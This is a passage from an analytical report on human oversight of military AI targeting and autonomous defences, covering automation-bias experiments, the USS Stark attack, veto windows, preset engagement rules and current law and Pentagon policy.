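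The advice to show people the underlying data is good if the data are right. In the simulation, the software made bad choices from good data, so people who saw the data could do better. Seeing the data would not have helped at Minab, where the target file itself was wrong.

### What time pressure does

A short deadline should make wrong advice harder to resist, because disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. In an experiment reported in *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023), people had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths, with or without a decision aid. The aid raised accuracy when it was right and caused extra errors when it was wrong. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on comparable cases with no aid.

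So a deadline could cut off exactly the reviews that would have caught an error, and under a veto those strikes would go ahead.

The measured effects of time pressure are less consistent than this reasoning suggests. Olson and Sarter found that pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter deadline and hidden features. Some of the extra changes probably came from people who couldn't see enough to be sure of their first answer.

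Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested the effect of time pressure by giving participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Salatino and colleagues note that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. In the first experiment, time pressure made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the second, it hurt performance only among people working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

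Rice and Keller (2009), as described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid more often and did as well as it would have alone, or better.

In a web-based experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to change a correct initial assessment to a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common.

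Much of the disagreement is about what to count. In a hypothetical example, an aid makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. Hurried reviewers accept them all, so they are right 95 times. Reviewers with more time catch four of the five errors but also reject ten good recommendations, so they are right 89 times. The hurried reviewers have higher overall accuracy, but if the recommendations were for strikes, they would approve five on wrong targets, while the slower reviewers would approve one.

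High accuracy under time pressure is poor evidence that a quick check is safe, because the machine may usually have been right and people may have stopped checking it. To test whether a check works, experimenters have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, as Rovira and colleagues did.

Reviewers can also run short of time because they have too much to supervise. In the simulation of missiles in flight mentioned earlier, performance fell at 16 missiles. Cummings and colleagues note that air traffic studies found a similar decline when people supervised more than 16 aircraft. Porat and colleagues put the limit at about 15 drones for an experienced operator watching for faults, but only with moderate automation. When their five operators used a paper checklist to compare 13 readings for each drone, checking one drone took about five minutes.

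The similar numbers are probably partly a coincidence, since the tasks differed so much, but the jump from one drone every five minutes to supervising 15 at once suggests that better displays can save a lot of time. Judging a target is harder than watching for faults, though, because no obvious colour can show that a school has opened inside a compound the way one can show that an engine is too hot.

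### Why better automation can hide its errors

In the battlefield simulation, wrong recommendations did more damage when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Similarly, in the air traffic experiment, an aid that was 75% reliable influenced people's choices less than a more reliable one. In a 1998 experiment with an automatic tracker, some participants failed to notice a reliable tracker's errors even though they had feedback and enough time to correct them.

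People have a good reason to check less as a machine improves. Someone who reviews 100 recommendations a day will see two errors a day if the machine is wrong once in 50, but only one every 50 days if it is wrong once in 5,000. At the lower error rate, the reviewer's checks will find nothing in most weeks, and the reviewer will have fewer examples from which to learn what an error looks like. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

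This doesn't mean that worse software would be safer. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and is right 60% of the time, and reviewers catch half of its 40 errors, leaving 20. Software that is right 80% of the time makes only 20 errors, so the result is no worse even if reviewers catch none of them. The better software leads to more mistakes only if reviewers were catching more than half of the worse software's errors and then largely stopped checking.

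A commander might accept a riskier target list because the software is very reliable and a person also checks every item. But if the person stops checking because the software is so reliable, the commander is relying on two safeguards but has only one. Any estimate of how many errors a reviewer will catch therefore has to come from tests with a machine about as reliable as the real one.

One remedy is to plant known errors among the real recommendations, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-rays. Reviewers then see more errors than the machine makes on its own, and supervisors can measure how many the reviewers catch. A military version would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone could act on them, because test data that got into a live system caused the nuclear false alarm of November 1979.

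### Deciding before seeing the advice

If recommendations replace people's own thinking, it might help to have reviewers look at the evidence and record a judgement before they see what the machine recommends. If the two disagreed, the reviewer would know to look again.

The luggage experiments give this idea some support. In the first experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the X-ray, and time pressure reduced their accuracy. In the second, they inspected the X-ray first, and time pressure did not reduce accuracy among people who had an aid. However, this comparison is between two separate experiments, and even in the second, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

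Committing to an answer first may also make people stubborn. When 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI, those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. So committing first seems to reduce automation bias partly by reducing the influence of all advice. That could be acceptable for a strike on a building, where refusing a good recommendation may cause only a day's delay, but it would be less acceptable for missile defence.

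People who make their own judgement first also don't always stick to it. Everyone in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues answered before seeing the advice, and some still gave up right answers. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done if they had.

The value of a first judgement depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. If planners preparing the Minab strike had recorded their own view from the target file, they would have written "naval base", and the software's matching answer would have looked like confirmation. They might have written "school" if they had worked from a recent satellite picture with no label.

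Recording first judgements also lets supervisors compare them later with the recommendations and the final decisions, which is useful even if recording them doesn't change what the reviewer decides. If a reviewer disagrees with the machine in 8% of first judgements but rejects only 0.5% of recommendations, supervisors can find out why the reviewer accepted the recommendation in the other disagreements. The machine may have had better evidence, or the reviewer may have felt unable to refuse.

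### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Rice and Keller's unhurried participants showed this tendency. The luggage screeners who did worse than their aid may have rejected good advice as well as following bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, at about 45% among the public and 44% among the cadets. These figures probably greatly exaggerate algorithm aversion. Like the 3.9% and 9.0% for wrong advice, they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. The researchers must therefore have counted more than four in five of the rounds with right advice as rejections.

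These could all be real rejections only if the cadets had started with the wrong answer in more than four in five of those rounds, after getting 77% right during practice. It is much more likely that in most of those rounds they were right from the start, saw that the AI agreed, and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in that answer. The measure therefore doesn't establish that refusing good advice is the bigger problem.

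They also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types, so it is more accurate to say the crew overlooked its correct altitude data.

Reviewers probably lean towards refusing or accepting a recommendation depending on which mistake they fear more. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A reviewer of planned strikes might therefore refuse when in doubt, because nobody is likely to blame them for a target that survived. An air-defence crew has the opposite incentive, since holding fire against a real missile could kill them.

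Training people to distrust machines would make them accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. Showing them how the machine reached its advice may work better. In an experiment described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. Those who were shown more of the reasoning behind the software's advice used it more accurately. Telling people how confident the software was didn't have this effect. But greater transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the advice, since an explanation that is easy to follow may persuade them whether or not it is correct.

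### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to use a realistic military task to directly compare people who check a machine's decision before it acts with people who are notified afterward. The simulations by Ruff and colleagues come closest, but they compared approval with a veto. The surveys and the luggage experiments tested how people respond to advice, and none included a group that learned of a decision only after the machine had carried it out.

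Such an experiment would be harder to design than the existing ones. To test notification fairly, it would need to give participants a long series of cases in which some errors share a cause that they could find and correct, unlike the unrelated cases in the aircraft survey. The researchers would also have to count delays against each arrangement, for instance by letting some real threats strike while a reviewer was still reading.

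When a machine is rarely wrong, an experiment needs many recommendations to compare how often reviewers miss its errors. Suppose reviewers let through 18% of wrong recommendations under one arrangement and 8% under another, the same gap as between the public and the cadets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 180 wrong recommendations in each group. If the machine were wrong 2% of the time, each group would have to review about 9,000 recommendations.

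This may be why experimenters so often use software that is wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, far more often than a sensible commander would accept. But an armed force could run the larger experiment. Thirty officers could check 9,000 recommendations in about five hours each, at one minute per recommendation. In practice they would need somewhat longer, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar and so provide less information than the same number of mistakes by different people.

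## Where can the check sit when there is no time to approve each action?

Waiting for a person to act can lead to deaths too. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The crew had used none of the ship's defensive missiles, guns or decoys.

### The attack on USS Stark

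Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a copy of his report with his opinions blacked out. The timeline below is based on his findings of fact, and some distances come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the fighter about 70 miles away |
| 21:03 | A sailor asks to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge of the control room says, "No, wait" |
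| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile; the officer notices the turn and orders warnings |
| 21:08 | Stark sends two radio warnings; the pilot fires the second missile |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Stark's crew had 11 minutes after the radar contact, four after the turn and about two after the first launch. They had permission to defend themselves, so they did not run out of time waiting for approval to fire. Their rules of engagement said, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The officer in charge thought the fighter would fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did. Iraq was close to being an ally, and its aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months.

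By the time he realised the fighter was heading for the ship, too few people were in place to respond. The technician who operated the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, had gone to the toilet. The weapons control post was empty, and the ensign sent to fill it first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. A lookout shouted that a missile was coming, but the warning never reached the officer in charge.

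The Phalanx gun can search for targets, judge the threat, fire and assess the result by itself, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. Glenn Brindel, captain of the USS Stark, said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The inquiry found that the gun was in stand-by, not manual, throughout the attack on the ship.

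Brindel's concern was reasonable, as later shootdowns of friendly aircraft showed, but avoiding that error increased the risk of missing a real missile. One of his sailors, the operator of the equipment that detects missile radars, had made a similar choice. He had turned off its audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him.

It is uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's opinion that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed". But the missiles came from near the edge of the arc Phalanx could cover, and Stark never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its self-tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. Unnamed officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been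 Malfunctioning* that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode.

The destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach better three days earlier. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, the crew radioed for identification, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The crew's steps were all reversible, so they could take them before deciding whether the pilot was hostile.

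The Navy reprimanded both Brindel and the officer in charge, who then left the service. In a more recent attack, Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile that was seconds from hitting USS Gravely, according to *Last line of defense* by RTX, the gun's manufacturer. RTX doesn't say there which mode the gun was in, and it has an obvious interest in the story.

### How little time there is

Stark's crew had minutes to prepare, but a person who has to approve each shot often has only seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* describes the Phalanx gun as a defence against missiles within about a mile of the ship. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives its range as a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic missiles as half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile would cross the gun's range in one to four seconds. The slower Exocet,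 at roughly 300 metres per second, would take about five seconds to cover the last mile. Even a primed Phalanx might need up to five seconds to fire, according to a 1987 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

Sea Sparrow, a missile that ships fire at incoming missiles, reaches further. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives its flight time as 6 to 25 seconds and describes its fire control as "manned only to intervene in automatic process". The table's times for land defences come from *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Patriot figure is the veto period described earlier.

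| Defence | Reported or calculated time |
|---|---|
| Vehicle protection against anti-tank rockets | Milliseconds |
| Defence of a base against rockets and mortar shells | Seconds after radar detection |
| Phalanx against a supersonic missile | 1 to 4 seconds while the missile is in range |
| Sea Sparrow against a missile or aircraft | 6 to 25 seconds for the interceptor's flight |
| Patriot in automatic mode | About 15 seconds for a veto |

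These figures measure different parts of an engagement, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But nobody could approve each shot by the system in the first row, and a person would have very little time to do so for the next two.

Even a longer deadline can be too short when many weapons arrive at once, in what is called a saturation attack. In a hypothetical attack, 12 drones a minute approach a town for five minutes, and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve four interceptions a minute, enough for 20 of the 60 drones. If the defences may fire only with approval, the other 40 get through.

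Now suppose one of the 60 objects is a friendly aircraft. If the operator must approve each shot, the defences can fire at the aircraft only if the operator reviews it and approves the shot by mistake. If the system fires unless somebody stops it, it will fire at all 59 drones, but the operator has only a one-in-three chance of looking at the aircraft in time.

Three operators could review 12 objects a minute, which matches the average rate of arrival. But if all 12 arrive at the start of the minute and the defences have to fire within 45 seconds, each operator can finish only three reviews in time, so three drones get through. An attacker can therefore exploit staffing based on the average rate by sending drones in bursts.

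The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues from Ukraine's experience that requiring approval for every interception during a drone attack can cause more deaths than letting a supervised system fire without it. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy Russian drones without approval for each one. The article doesn't compare casualties, but its argument is plausible when most approaching objects are enemy drones.

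The same article raises a different problem with Avengers, Ukrainian software that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate. Adding staff can often solve this problem, though it would not help when a missile is one second from a ship. If each review took five minutes, 12,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. Most of the targets would have to stay put for long enough, and the analysts would have to be available, which is difficult in a country short of soldiers.

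### What a veto window can catch

A veto window begins once the system has detected an object, labelled it and displayed the engagement it is about to carry out. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, describes a related control on Phalanx, a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target after the automatic process has begun.

How long an operator has to decide depends on how much of the defence the system's designers are willing to give up. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. To intercept it at Sea Sparrow's longest optimum range, 6.5 kilometres, the ship has to launch about 20 seconds after detection. To intercept it at the shortest, 1.5 kilometres, the ship can launch after about 55 seconds. Waiting gives the operator 35 more seconds to think, but gives up the chance of a second shot if the first one misses.

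In either case, the operator can catch errors that are obvious from the screen or from recent memory, such as a helicopter that has just taken off from the ship's own deck. Errors that the operator can discover only by calling another ship are much harder to catch in 20 seconds. A veto would also have worked with the empty posts on Stark, because the system would have fired at the missiles without anyone at the controls. But with no one there to veto it, the system would also have fired at a friendly aircraft it had mislabelled.

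### Deciding before the attack

Commanders can make some of the decisions hours earlier. Aboard warships with the Aegis combat system, the commander selects among preset rules of engagement that allow different amounts of automation for different threats. The system then acts within those rules, so the commander doesn't approve every interception. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, describes this practice in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop: Battlefield Maps for Drone Autonomy* (2026).

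In a simplified example, a ship fires automatically only at objects that fly below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. The rule covers an Exocet missile skimming the sea. It would not have covered Iran Air flight 655, which was above 12,000 feet and flying at about 200 metres per second. The rule would also exclude slow drones, so the commander would need another arrangement for them, perhaps approving each shot, since drones take longer to arrive.

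Preset rules can catch mistakes that somebody has foreseen, but they work badly when the criteria are too broad, as Patriot's were in the Tornado shootdown. They can also fail when the measurements are wrong. The misaligned Iranian launcher made an airliner leaving Tehran appear to be approaching, so a rule that excluded departing aircraft would not have protected the airliner.

Preset rules can control how a crew prepares for an attack rather than when it fires. Sharp's inquiry gives the Exocet missile a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. If a standing order had required the Stark's crew to fill every post and turn the ship whenever an armed aircraft came within 45 miles, they would have been ready before the fighter turned, even if they still thought an attack unlikely.

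### Limits on place, time and target

Carey argues that preset rules suit a ship better than a fast attack drone, because a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in one flight. Rules strict enough for the village would remove most of the benefit of autonomy elsewhere, and the commander may have no radio link to change them with.

He proposes a map, loaded before launch, that divides the battlefield into cells. Commanders rate the risk in each cell and set the most autonomy a drone may use there, for a limited time. A drone certified to attack a defined type of target might do so by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly forces. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher certification or direct human control. When the time runs out, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode. The drone can apply these limits without a radio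 link because it needs only a clock and an estimate of its position.

Limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack reduce the harm from misidentification. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, it can't attack the tractor outside the permitted map cells. Inside them, the check depends on the map's accuracy, and a family may return to an empty farm an hour after somebody has marked it as safe to attack. A shorter time limit reduces that risk but makes the staff redraw the map more often.

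A drone can also misjudge its own position, because onboard navigation drifts when jamming blocks satellite signals. If its estimate could be 400 metres out, the hospital's cell needs a margin of at least 400 metres. Carey proposes barring a system from operating autonomously in a cell where its position is too uncertain. This rule would be useful, but on a crowded battlefield it could leave few places where the drone may attack by itself.

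### Watching for patterns

A person who can't review each engagement can still watch many of them and stop the system if something looks wrong. Suppose 1% of a system's engagements are normally mistakes, and a software fault raises the rate to 20%. The next 20 engagements would include about four mistakes, where there would usually be none, so a supervisor should notice the fault quickly.

A smaller change is much harder to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the supervisor would need about 900 engagements for an 80% chance of distinguishing the change from bad luck. By then the system would have made about 18 mistakes. Monitoring therefore works best for detecting large faults, and it works only if somebody finds out which engagements were mistakes.

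Supervisors can monitor the reviewers as well as the machine. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates close to 100% under heavy workload as a warning sign. Such a rate could also mean the recommendations are very good, so it is a reason to investigate, perhaps by planting known errors.

### Approving before the link is lost

On the front line in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between an attack drone and its operator shortly before impact. Some drones can finish the attack by themselves once the operator has locked on to a target. Carey says the operator's role then often ends while the drone is still hundreds of metres from the target.

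A person who gives approval at lock-on is still approving a particular target, and can catch a wrong choice made before the lock but not a change after it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a child to come out of a house or for the tracking software to switch from one vehicle to another. Approval at lock-on is therefore safer for an isolated armoured vehicle than for a car in a busy street.

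Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so their operators can keep watching and steering until impact. Where such drones are practical, the risk of losing the radio link is a weaker reason to give up the last human check.

### Should approval come at the point of force?

Ray Ramos thinks it should, at least in close ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

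He writes that he might have decided differently if AI had combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions. But he wants a person to make the lethal decision because soldiers have to judge what people intend, and he says AI does not judge. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

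His own mistake is weak evidence for having a final approver, because he was that approver, had unusually good support, and still got it wrong. It better supports looking for contradictory information before firing. His exception for the sky is also too generous, since most of the mistaken shootdowns described earlier happened there. But neither point affects his argument about the child, which is that a soldier may notice something nobody thought to tell the software to look for.

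Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes nearly the opposite view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a white van that might be carrying explosives. If the van's movement, timing and other cues are reliable enough to guide a soldier's judgement, he argues, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, a tired soldier's intuition is a poor basis for a life-and-death decision. A situation too unusual for the software will probably also be too unusual for a person with seconds to decide.

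Santoro wants political and military leaders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. To take an invented example, suppose one white van in 1,000 carries a bomb, and a rule identifies 95% of the bombs but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless vans. Forces following the rule would attack about 20 harmless vans for every bomb. Deciding in advance lets planners see that ratio and reject the rule, which a soldier looking at one suspicious van can't do.

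He would keep people in operations to monitor the system for the kinds of patterns described above and intervene when it goes wrong. But he rejects relying mainly on a person who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses".

Santoro's argument shows only that a reviewer limited to the machine's own output would add little. It doesn't show this for a reviewer with separate information, such as the captain of USS Sides, who had a separate radar and correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988. Santoro's proposal also puts a lot of trust in the designers, because a badly chosen setting can repeat the same error wherever forces use the system until monitoring reveals it, while a mistaken officer may cause one wrong strike.

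Settings chosen in advance also leave out whatever nobody anticipated. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that no targeting system can be trained on every factor that might matter to a decision to kill. A system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that the soldier is carrying a wounded civilian, which is a reason not to attack, if its designers hadn't included a category for that.

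They don't think putting a person in or on the loop solves the problem by itself, and they describe judgement as a limited resource. If judgement is limited, people who must approve hundreds of routine interceptions may have less attention left for the one case that needs it.

This is a good argument for checks at several points. Before a mission, people can decide which errors are tolerable and where the weapon may operate. During the mission, they can approve attacks on people if there is time, and otherwise watch for faults. The Cipher Brief recommends a similar division, with human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and supervised automation for large defensive attacks.

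The hardest cases fall between those two, when a person has perhaps 30 seconds and the target might be either a threat or a civilian. Santoro would rely on the settings and Ramos on the soldier. The better choice probably depends on whether the soldier can see anything the system can't detect. If so, 30 seconds may be enough to notice it. Otherwise, the soldier has little basis for overruling the system, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many people would go along with it.

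### Would a five-second minimum help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt, including those that protect vehicles or counter rockets and mortar shells. The group also proposes requiring proof that AI systems are reliable before the military buys them.

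The number comes from three kinds of evidence:

- In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, people with less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding kept improving noticeably until about seven seconds.
- In research on identifying friendly forces in combat, position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.
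- The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds.

The driving studies make it plausible that one or two seconds is too short to judge a target, but they don't show that five seconds is enough. A driver needs to know where the other cars are, while an operator may need to find out whether the label on the screen is correct, perhaps by checking another sensor.

The combat study doesn't support an upper limit either, although Americans for Responsible Innovation treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting starts to have real drawbacks. Late position data harms identification because the information is old, and that differs from a reviewer spending ten seconds studying fresh information.

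The Patriot case is evidence against a five-second minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it. If that is right, five seconds is too short. The group acknowledges that the minimum wouldn't have solved the Patriot crew's problem, but says meaningful oversight requires it, along with training and better displays. That is a fair defence of having some minimum, but it gives little reason to choose five seconds over 15 when the target can wait.

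A larger problem is that the exceptions cover incoming munitions, but the system or the crew has to decide what counts as one. Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the crew of USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for anti-ship missiles in 2024. Both engagements would probably have been exempt because of the mistake that a check needed to catch.

The other cases lasted too long for the rule to matter. Rogers took more than three minutes to decide to fire at the Iranian airliner, the officer who described reviewing Lavender's targets in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each, and the planners at Minab had days.

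The rule would barely slow a large campaign. At five seconds each, one person could take 83 minutes to approve 1,000 recommendations, about the number of targets that American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran. If the waiting periods could overlap, an operator could wait five seconds and then approve twenty recommendations that had appeared together, after an average of a quarter of a second on each. Congress could prevent this by requiring five seconds of one person's attention per target, but the military would then have to record what the person was looking at.

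It also matters what happens when the five seconds end. The group says it wants the default to be semi-autonomous operation, where a person has to approve. But it also describes the five-second minimum as time that must pass between a recommendation and an attack. If Congress adopted only that second wording, a system could wait five seconds and then fire at a person while the operator was looking elsewhere.

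Waivers are harder to judge. Commanders may need them, especially if an enemy's weapons fire without delay, but the pressure to waive the rule would be greatest in an intense war, when reviewers are also most overloaded. Notifying Congress would show how often commanders used the waiver, but not whether the reviews that did take place caught any errors.

The proposal still has some value because it would rule out systems that attack people the instant software recommends it, unless a commander had granted a waiver. Five seconds might also let an operator correct a slip, such as selecting the wrong vehicle on a screen. The delay would usually matter little, since a truck at 60 kilometres per hour travels only about 80 metres in that time.

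Five seconds is far too short a minimum for a building. The group would let commanders require more time when civilians are nearby or a strike is hard to reverse, but a legal minimum can easily become normal practice, particularly when a force wants to strike more targets. A more useful rule for buildings would require an independent check, however many minutes it takes.

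## What do current rules and bills require?

The five-second minimum is still only a proposal. The rules already in force rarely specify a length of time. Most require verification, judgement or simply someone to be responsible, rather than a person's approval of each shot.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to verify mainly affects the steps before authorisation, while the duty to cancel lasts until nobody can stop the weapon.

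Neither duty requires a particular person to press "approve". What is feasible depends on the time and information available. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with five seconds left can do very little to verify that an incoming object is a missile. Planners who have several days before striking a building can look at a recent picture, ask another agency or postpone the strike. The law therefore calls for more checking when waiting carries less risk, although it doesn't specify how much.

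The duty to cancel applies only once the mistake becomes apparent, so in practice it offers no protection if nobody is watching the target or if nobody watching can stop the weapon. Another article of the protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. But planners who read the file on the school in Minab would have had no such doubt, since the file described a military building.

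More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan are not parties either. The protocol itself therefore didn't bind the United States when it struck Minab.

Customary law, which binds states through their general practice and acceptance, probably fills most of that gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, concluded in a 2005 study that the duties to verify and to cancel bind every state. The Pentagon also tells commanders, in its manual on the law of war, to take feasible precautions before an attack. But states disagree about what is customary. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey accepted a text with similar duties but denied that this made them settled customary law,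 according to an automatic UN transcript.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
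| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as ten tanks on a certain road, and not a type of target. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons are the closest of the three to having a human in the loop, but the person may do very little. Software can find, identify and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator selects the targets. That selection might take one second, and it might come long before the shot.

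The directive requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also permits weapons that choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, so the phrase can't mean approval of each engagement. A commander can exercise the judgement earlier, by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level of human judgement would suit every weapon and situation.

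The weapon itself does need approval. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. The controls must also show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, information the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed.

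Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles against objects in sudden or mass attacks.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still be tested and allow appropriate human judgement. The exemption for defences is reasonable when there are only seconds to respond, but it probably covers Patriot's automatic mode.

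A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons. Maven, the software that recommended the Minab site, helps people choose targets but doesn't attack them, so the directive doesn't appear to cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Before the armed forces use a weapon that needs senior review, the reviewers must verify that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs. Applying a similar rule to targeting software could help by exposing a database that was going out of date. But software that left the final selection to people might count as semi-autonomous and escape the review.

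The directive binds the Pentagon's staff and commanders, but it isn't a law, and the department can rewrite it. In Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon official explained that the directive set requirements and didn't prohibit any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy at the Pentagon and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, thought its basic approach was sound. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

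### The 2026 doctrine and the missing revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reporters read it, and NDTV republished their article. The doctrine covers the whole targeting sequence. A new chapter on the future describes a move from today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

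"Human monitoring" could mean, for example, that a person has 30 seconds to veto each strike, or that they watch a list of strikes that have already happened. The difference matters a great deal when the target is a building, but Bloomberg's report doesn't specify what the term means.

The chapter describes what the military may need and doesn't by itself permit a new weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't provide any. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so its cautions are weaker than a legal ban.

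The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm and suggests that AI could test whether information is true by comparing data from several platforms. This check would be independent only if the platforms had observed the target separately.

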